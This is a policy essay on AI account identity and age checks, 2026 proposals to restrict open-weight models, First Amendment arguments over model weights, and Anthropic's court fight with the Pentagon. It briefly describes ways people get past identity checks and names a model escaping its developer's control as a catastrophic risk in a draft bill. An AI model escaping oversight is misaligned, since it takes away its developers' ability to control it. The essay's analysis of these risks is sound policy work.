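Vetting for biology focuses on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and have someone responsible for watching for insider threats. OpenAI has a separate, more capable life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for approved organizations. Anthropic runs a similar program for biologists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos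 5.2*, the company limits that model to vetted organizations.

The rules about insiders address a weakness of identity checks, which show who someone is but not what they intend. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check of identity and affiliation.

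Civil-liberties groups have less to object to in these programs than in a universal check. A refused applicant can still use the ordinary model, and most people never need the restricted abilities. But the programs let a few companies decide who counts as a legitimate researcher.

### Anthropic's June 2026 policy

Anthropic's checks on ordinary users caused more alarm. Its revised privacy policy, published on June 8, 2026, and effective from July 8, allows the company to ask users to verify their age or identity. The policy covers consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max) but not business accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

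Anthropic may collect a document scan, a selfie and a geometric template of the user's face, which some laws treat as biometric data (PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*). Illinois, for example, imposes penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation on companies that collect such templates without proper consent.

Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it keeps them. Anthropic's staff can look at the records, for instance to review an appeal, but the company does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* promises not to use the data for training or marketing. It makes an exception for valid legal demands and gives no date by which Persona must delete the images.

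Anthropic's public statements and its help page differ on who faces these checks. A spokesperson said that the requirement concerned a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). According to the help page, users may also be asked to verify when they try to use certain capabilities, or during "routine platform integrity checks". Both descriptions may be accurate if routine checks are rare, but the policy does not limit the company to flagged accounts.

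The policy came out before the US government imposed the export controls that temporarily cut off Anthropic's newest models that June, and the company denied any connection. Some commentators did connect the two. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that Anthropic wanted to make the models available again.

The policy also leaves open what happens to a user who refuses. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that under European law consent is valid only if refusing carries no penalty. If a flagged user has to choose between a face scan and losing the account, agreeing to the scan is hard to call consent. Anthropic lists other legal grounds, including its legitimate interests, so a court might not have to rely on consent.

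Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans, slightly more than one in ten of those appealed. These figures cover every kind of violation, and most of the period came before the new policy, but they show that flagging catches innocent users. Some of those users might willingly show a passport to get their accounts back. Users did not appeal 96.5 percent of the bans. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers, but some of their owners may have given up.

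### Evidence that the checks stop attackers

Neither company's description of its program includes the number of attackers turned away. The available evidence, which is mostly indirect, suggests that identity checks work better against large numbers of fake accounts than against one determined person.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which lets each person verify only one account, they would have needed about 24,000 people or sets of documents. This would have been possible but slow and expensive, and buying so many documents might have attracted attention.

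An attacker who needs only one account has an easier task. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a fake identity image costing $15 had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's check. OpenAI and Anthropic reject scans and screenshots and may ask for a selfie, which makes that trick harder. But a criminal can pay someone with genuine identity documents to pass the check and hand over the login. Physical security keys make an account harder to steal, but they do not stop its owner from lending the key.

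North Korea has shown that a government can get people past identity checks. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean technology workers get jobs under false names. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities and deceived more than 300 companies. Employers normally learn more about a new employee than an AI company learns about a subscriber.

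Vetting may still prevent one common form of deception. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations, partly by pretending to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. Anyone can make that claim in a chat, but an applicant to a vetted program has to support it with company records and a named employee. This requirement would probably stop many impostors, though not one who set up a real company first.

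Resold access is another gap in the identity checks. Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reports that businesses in China had long found ways around Anthropic's restrictions. A co-founder of a Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code just after the checks began, although he did not know whether they were the cause. If they were, the checks have some effect on people who previously got around the rules.

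Identity checks may also affect people who did nothing wrong. Holders of Russian passports complained of suspensions after the checks, including a paying subscriber living in New Zealand (Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026)). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, users lost access because the document meant to show they were trustworthy revealed their nationality.

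None of these checks applies to a person who runs an open-weight model at home. OpenAI acknowledged this when it launched its cybersecurity program, predicting that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It argued that defenders should get the best tools first. By that reasoning, the checks are useful as long as closed models stay well ahead, and defenders have to use that time to repair their software. The checks would help much less with weaknesses that society could not fix in advance, such as vulnerability to a new disease.

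Companies could produce better evidence by hiring skilled testers to try to pass verification with borrowed identity documents, then publishing how many succeeded and how much it cost. They could also report how much serious misuse they found among verified and unverified accounts, although attackers who avoid verification would complicate the comparison.

### State and federal rules on chatbots and children

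Supporters of age checks point to cases such as that of Juliana Peralta of Colorado, who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported on her mother and on technology companies' attempts to have key products exempted from new state rules. The case alone does not show what caused her death. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72 percent of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once.

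Lawmakers have disagreed about whether companies must find out which users are children. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to users of every age, so users do not have to prove how old they are. Companies must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users of any age. For users the company knows to be minors, the chatbot must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human, and the company must take reasonable steps to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images. Limiting these duties to known minors reduces the law's effect on privacy, because companies do not have to check anyone's age, but it also gives careless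 companies a reason to avoid finding out which users are minors.

A separate California law, signed in October 2025, would partly fill that gap from 2027. It requires makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age or birth date when somebody sets up a device, and to pass an age range to apps. The law doesn't require an identity document, so a child who sets up a phone alone can lie about their age.

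The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, took the opposite approach to New York's. The original bill would have required an account for almost any general chatbot and made companies verify every user's age, including existing customers'. Companies could have used government identification or another commercially reasonable method that reliably distinguished adults from minors, but not a birth date typed in by the user. They would then have had to keep minors away from AI companions, which the bill defined as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional relationships or therapy. Companies would have faced penalties of up to $100,000.

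The original text therefore required far more people to prove their age than its ban affected. The ban applied only to minors using AI companions, but an adult who wanted help with a spreadsheet would also have had to prove her age. The narrowed text of 2026 concentrates on companions, which removes much of the burden on adults who use chatbots for work or research. It remains uncertain which chatbots count as companions, because someone can confide in a general chatbot every night, and a court would have to decide whether its maker designed it for that purpose.

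The narrower scope does not satisfy people who object to the check itself. An adult who talks to a companion chatbot about her marriage may have more reason to stay anonymous than one who asks a chatbot about spreadsheets.

Congress was also working on several other bills. The House passed a package of child-safety measures by a large majority on June 29, 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). A Senate committee later approved four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

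Meanwhile, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many of the bills copied ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification. Ambrose preferred parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls avoid checking every user's age, but they depend on a parent who knows about the chatbot and has time to set them up.

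### How accurately software estimates age

NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested six age-estimation programs in 2024 on about 11.5 million photographs from government databases. On visa photographs, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in NIST's 2014 test. The programs usually made larger errors on women's faces than on men's.

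An average error of 3.1 years leads to many mistakes near an age limit. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, the standard deviation would be about 3.9 years, and the software would judge about 30 percent of 16-year-olds to be 18 or older. Real programs may do better on teenagers than this average suggests, and newer ones may be more accurate in general, but they would still misjudge some people near the limit.

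Companies can reduce such mistakes by raising the limit, for example by accepting only people who look at least 25. In the same calculation, only about 1 percent of 16-year-olds would get through, but the software would also turn away 90 percent of 20-year-olds and 10 percent of 30-year-olds. Those adults would need to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document.

The Australian government commissioned trials of age checks before it barred children under 16 from social media. In early results that the public broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025, face scans estimated people's ages to within 18 months in 85 percent of cases. The software mistook some 15-year-olds for people in their twenties or thirties.

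Even a small error rate affects many adults on a popular service. If a chatbot had 700 million adult users and wrongly classed one in a hundred as children, seven million adults would have to appeal or accept a child's settings.

Children can also avoid the check. Soon after Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025, people found they could fool one face scan with a video game character. David Lang and colleagues used internet searches to study American state laws on pornography in 2025. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48 percent. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24 percent.

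Search data doesn't identify who was searching, so the study cannot show how many children the laws kept out. It does suggest that a rule only reputable companies follow sends some users to worse ones. The same could happen with companion chatbots, some of which run on open-weight models from little-known developers. Supporters can reasonably answer that a barrier need not stop every child, just as few people think shops should stop checking ages because teenagers sometimes buy alcohol with fake cards.

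### Breaches of identity data

Two breaches in 2025 are good evidence for EFF's warning that hackers will target stores of identity documents. In October, Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a company that handled its customer support. The breach may have exposed photographs of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. Three months earlier, hackers had taken around 13,000 selfies and identity photographs from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated.

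Supporters of age checks can respond that the documents in the Discord case leaked from the support system, not from the automated age check, and that a company that deletes each image immediately can't leak it later. Anthropic says Yoti deletes images immediately. But every system that estimates ages makes mistakes, and the people it misjudges will send documents to somebody when they appeal, so an assessment of the risk has to include appeals.

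It is harder to protect users by deleting their data when identity checks are meant to prevent misuse, because a company needs some lasting record to recognize a banned user who comes back, although it could keep less than a full passport scan. Persona holds the images from Anthropic's identity checks. According to The Next Web, outsiders could access about 2,500 of Persona's files on a server authorized for US government work, though nobody has fully described how sensitive the files were. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users protested, mainly about Persona's ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

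These cases show that breaches happen, but not how often they happen. Seventy thousand people is a small share of Discord's users and an unknown share of those who had submitted documents. A stolen passport image can also do harm for years, because its owner cannot change her face or date of birth as she could a password.

### People without identity papers

A document check also excludes people who have no documents. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated that about 2.6 million adult American citizens had no government photo identification. Many more had an expired license. Worldwide, the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts expired or digital documents, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list.

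Many of those people can still use a chatbot, because current checks apply only to some users and some models. Under a rule like the original GUARD Act, more people would have lost access. The bill allowed other reliable methods of verifying age, but a face scan would help a 19-year-old without a license much less than a 50-year-old without one, because software can't reliably distinguish a 19-year-old from a minor.

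### Anonymity and the courts

Fight for the Future objects to the loss of anonymity itself, whether or not data is breached or people lack identity documents. American courts have had to decide how much weight to give that objection. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that the state may keep such material from children and therefore needs some way to check ages, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It compared the check to showing identification in a shop. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work.

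The decision weakened the claim that compulsory age checks are always unconstitutional. But it gives chatbot laws only limited support, because it concerned material that minors have no constitutional right to see. Most chatbot conversations are about ordinary subjects, such as homework, so a law that made everyone prove their age before using a chatbot would burden speech that is lawful for children as well as adults.

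Courts have ruled both for and against enforcing broader age-check laws. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That December, a federal judge in Texas provisionally blocked a law requiring app stores to verify every user's age. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door.

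A rule limited to companion chatbots would be easier to defend than one covering all chatbots, because it burdens fewer conversations and addresses a more specific harm. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, proceed over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if other judges agree, an age check applies to the user, who still has a right to speak and to receive information.

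## Proposals to restrict open-weight models in 2026

The gap that open-weight models leave in identity checks mattered little while those models were weak, but it had become more important by July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration was discussing a ban on Chinese models.

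### Kimi K3 and the discussion of a ban

In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, an export blacklist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The listing would in effect have required American companies to get a license to use those companies' models. After K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

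The government's main complaint was about copying. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In distillation, a developer trains one model to give answers similar to those a strong model gave to a very large number of questions. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Developers often do it with their own models, but Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to do it with Claude. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had run the largest such operation it knew of.

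Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, doubted the accusation against Moonshot. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he wrote that several people he had spoken to didn't see how Moonshot could have copied Fable 5 so quickly. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 appeared, and the Anthropic model was unavailable for part of that time. Moonshot could still have copied earlier Claude models. Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data could probably show whether Moonshot copied any of them.

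Even if the government's accusation against Moonshot is true, it is a weak reason to restrict open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) pointed out that the government was complaining about fraudulent access and chip smuggling. Moonshot could have done both without releasing K3's weights.

### The open letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter published on July 24, 2026, urges Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The 25 companies and organizations that signed it include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The letter doesn't mention China, but it came four days after reports that the administration was again considering a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

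The signers argued that open weights help startups and universities and let customers keep control of their data. They conceded that open weights carry risks, but they expected attackers to use advanced AI anyway and argued that defenders therefore need models of comparable ability. They wanted specific laws against unlawful copying, without broad limits on distillation.

None of the original signers sold access to a closed frontier model. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that two companies that did, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared a wary position on open models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had called such models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced ones, though people who want AI development to slow down might consider that an advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to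 President Trump, warned that extra scrutiny of open models could help the largest companies keep out competitors.

OpenAI and Google then signed Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), over the weekend. That left Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter contains no requests to developers and does not commit anyone to publish a model.

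Many signers had a financial interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted, for instance, that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. EFF, the ACLU, CDT and EPIC are not on Microsoft's list of signers, and the letter does not mention free speech. As with chip tracking, companies made the most prominent case against restrictions, mostly on economic and security grounds.

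### Anthropic's reasons and Masnick's criticism

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own statement on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He opposed forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models because most of those likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He argued that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition without reducing the danger.

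Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing a model's weights makes no difference to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army. He also worried that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models might be riskier in this respect, because developers can't easily monitor their use or withdraw them.

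He proposed tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, mostly to address the first fear. To address the second, he proposed mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would need to agree. He thought it might, because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

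Masnick read this as opposing a ban while supporting bans on whatever makes open models good. He asked why anyone should also crack down on distillation if tests can find dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them. He concluded that a crackdown "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that compulsory testing can turn into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage.

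His point about distillation is right about misuse by individuals, but it does not address Amodei's main fear, a secret military model. An American testing law would not apply to such a model, while making distillation harder might slow its development. Anthropic would still profit from harder distillation, and The Next Web observed that it was the only company in the dispute that could point to direct commercial harm.

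The warning about testing is harder to answer. Amodei's exemption would spare small developers, but he does not explain in his statement what happens to a model that fails. If the developer can't publish it, the test amounts to a license. If the developer can still publish it, the test only informs people about a danger that can't be removed after the model is released.

The two men also disagree about whether openness improves security. Masnick compared open models to open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and maintainers fix them quickly. The comparison works for software that defenders use, because they want the fixed version, but it works less well for a model's own safeguards, because an attacker can keep the old copy. Amodei expected biology to favor attackers especially. He argued that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing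 and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

### The evidence from 2026

On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

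This is much better evidence of misuse than researchers had in 2024, but it doesn't establish how much risk the open models added, because attackers without them might have bought more resold access. To estimate that, investigators would have to record which model each attacker used and what the alternative would have cost. Even a small saving could matter, since a cheaper attack is worth trying on more victims. The report is also evidence only about hacking, not biological weapons.

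Moonshot tried to limit its next model's hacking ability before publishing it. When the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The Next Web reported these figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), along with the previous model's score of 33 percent. The score therefore rose by 48 points instead of 57.5, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

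Filtering worked better in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested it on biology in small models. This is likely because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The scores also don't show how the model would perform after an attacker retrained it on the missing material. They suggest that each new open model can add substantially to the capabilities of the last, although marginal risk depends on the best available alternative, which may not be Moonshot's earlier model. They also show that a Chinese developer was willing to give up some performance for safety, which makes Amodei's hope for limited cooperation a little more plausible.

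The gap between open and closed models has shrunk. MIRI put it at about two years in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that it averaged about three months. In December 2026 the best open models are still some months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on a broad index of ability on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If officials find a dangerous capability in a closed model today, they may therefore have less than a year before anyone can download a model with a similar capability.

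Open models can add substantial risk even if they trail closed models by only a short time. Anthropic limits its strongest hacking model to vetted organizations, so an open model of equal ability would give the same capabilities to everyone Anthropic had turned away. An open model that only matched a closed one already on public sale would add less risk, mainly from people using it without safeguards or monitoring. Averages across many benchmarks can't distinguish these cases, because a model may lag in mathematics and still be very good at finding software flaws.

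### What the federal bills would require

A law could affect the publication of model weights by requiring disclosure, letting the government block a release, or making developers wait for permission. The draft Great American AI Act relies almost entirely on disclosure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have to publish a report on a new frontier model's risks and intended uses before or when they deployed it. Nobody would have to approve the report, so a developer could publish it and the weights on the same day.

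Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials could stop the release of certain models they judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Representative Jay Obernolte wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would set up federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a bipartisan safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,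 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would examine models periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

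This draft would let a developer publish unless the government intervened, so it is not a licensing system. An order's effect on open weights would depend heavily on when the evaluators finish. If they finish before release, an order could keep the weights private. If a periodic review finds the danger six months after release, an order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but people could keep using the ones they already have.

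The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most restrictive of the 2026 bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Developers could not build the most advanced models, so they would have no weights to publish. The magazine Reason argued that the ban would also criminalize some of today's AI. If so, the ban could cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and the government could not find every copy.

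These proposals also raise the question of whether developers are responsible for altered versions of their models. Under an ordinary duty of care, a company may be responsible for a stranger's crime if the crime was foreseeable and the company failed to take reasonable precautions. Removing a model's safeguards is so cheap that every developer can foresee somebody doing it. Unless the Senate bill limits responsibility for altered copies, a cautious company might keep its weights private even without an official order. Similarly, if Congress banned precursor traits, it would have to decide whether the original developer also breaks the law when a stranger gives a published model a forbidden trait through further training.

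### California's changes for open developers

California lawmakers had already considered how to treat altered models when drafting SB 1047. The first version, in February 2024, made the original developer responsible for every modified copy. That spring, Senator Scott Wiener added an exception for copies that someone else had retrained with at least a quarter of the original computing power. The final text replaced that test with the $10 million spending threshold. It also changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to the more familiar one of reasonable care, and reserved a seat on a new nine-member board for the open-source community.

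Neither exception covered the low-cost changes that critics feared most. SB 53, which became law after the veto, has no such liability clause. Developers must publish safety information when they deploy a model, which the law defines to include letting others copy or modify it. A company can therefore release a model's weights and still comply. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million, which excludes most startups and universities. The law also calls for a plan for a public computing cluster that researchers could use.

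These changes made the rules much less burdensome for open developers. They also left SB 53 with no specific remedy when someone alters a published model and causes a disaster. Victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have to persuade a court that publishing the weights was careless.

### Whether weights are speech

Opponents of a federal publication rule would probably challenge it under the First Amendment. The argument for treating weights as speech runs roughly as follows:

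1. The First Amendment protects source code, as the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger*.
2. Weights convey information too, since researchers can study them to learn how a model represents a concept.
3. A model's answers are protected too. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information whatever its source, and on the editorial choices that developers make when they select training data and set a model's guardrails.
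4. The government can't avoid these protections by restricting the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.
5. A license requirement would therefore be a prior restraint, and a rule aimed at what a model tells people would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means.

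One article in Lawfare took much the same view, treating language models as "pure speech".

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison with source code because weights mainly function as instructions for machines, and people don't read them to learn each other's ideas. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against sharing dangerous weights would apply because of what the weights do. Courts have upheld such limits even on source code. In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not its ideas.

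This reply seems convincing for a model that breaks into computers on its own, since the software's actions cause the harm. It is less convincing for a model that explains how to make a virus more contagious. That model's dangerous function is to provide information, so a court might find it hard to separate what the weights do from the information the model provides. The government would have a stronger case for restricting hacking agents than models that answer questions about biology, although many people fear the biology models more.

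Speech protection also would not guarantee that opponents won. The Sixth Circuit called for intermediate scrutiny of rules on code, which means a rule must serve an important interest and burden speech no more than necessary. A rule covering only a few models that had failed a good test might meet that standard, but a ban on all Chinese open-weight models probably would not fit the danger as closely. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, but largely because the app collected data on Americans. A model that someone downloads and runs at home need not send any data to China.

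### Licensing with First Amendment safeguards

Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. Lawmakers don't have to wait for the courts to decide the question, because the protections would make the law more likely to survive if weights turned out to be speech, and Congress would lose little by including them if weights did not.

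The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film, and prove its case there. Any restraint before the judge ruled had to be brief. The Ninth Circuit applied these requirements to encryption code in the opinion it later withdrew. To restrict model weights, Congress would also have to define the forbidden capabilities clearly, so that officials could not reject a model because they disliked its politics or country of origin.

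Anthropic's draft comes fairly close to this on one point. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, from The Next Web, reports that the government would have to show a court that the risk was imminent and catastrophic. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, as Stan described it, it would be up to the company to go to court. That difference matters most to small developers, because a university laboratory might give up on a blocked model where Nvidia could afford a lawsuit.

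Safety advocates can reasonably object to copying the film rules, which let a cinema show a film if the censor misses its deadline, because a court can still stop later screenings but cannot recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. Advocates might therefore want an agency's silence to count as a refusal, but that would let officials suppress a model by doing nothing. Congress could instead let a judge grant a short extension if the agency shows that its tests have found something specific and need more time.

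## Cases in which both sides joined forces, 2025 to 2026

EFF spent much of 2026 supporting Anthropic in court because the company had refused to let the US military use its Claude models to spy on Americans, even though the two disagreed about regulating model releases. In June EFF told Congress that limits on which models companies may release were unnecessary, and a month later Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests before release. Groups from both sides have also opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, and they agree on some duties for AI companies.

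### What Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and believed that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

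The *ACLU CDT Anthropic Amicus Brief* (2026), which the two groups filed as outside parties to the case, describes a gap in the law. Federal agencies buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers, and no statute forbids this, even when the agencies would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain the data. If an analyst needed an hour to reconstruct one person's movements and contacts from such records, a million people would take about 500 working years. No agency could do that by hand, but it might with AI. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" could therefore permit surveillance that many people would assume was illegal.

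Anthropic's restriction gave Americans only weak protection. It existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon could also switch to a supplier with no such restriction. Congress could protect Americans whichever supplier the Pentagon used by requiring a warrant for purchased data.

### The supply-chain designation

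On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work.

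Hegseth based the formal designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of those laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other law before a federal judge in California.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from a broad range of Anthropic's supporters. EFF filed one with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and Catholic theologians also filed, as did the Institute for Progress, whose researcher Tao Burga defends chip tracking. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein denies any general First Amendment right to distribute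 model weights, but he too filed a brief objecting to the government's punishment of Anthropic.

*AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) explained EFF's argument that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public refusal. The argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is right about the dangers of AI, so people who disagree about those dangers can all make it.

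### Why two courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. EFF's *Deeplinks Blog* quoted a description of them as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the Pentagon had backed away from its argument that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed software, and relied mainly on a lack of trust. Lin noted that a few days before the sanctions, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security, and that immediately after the sanctions, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with it. She found neither consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

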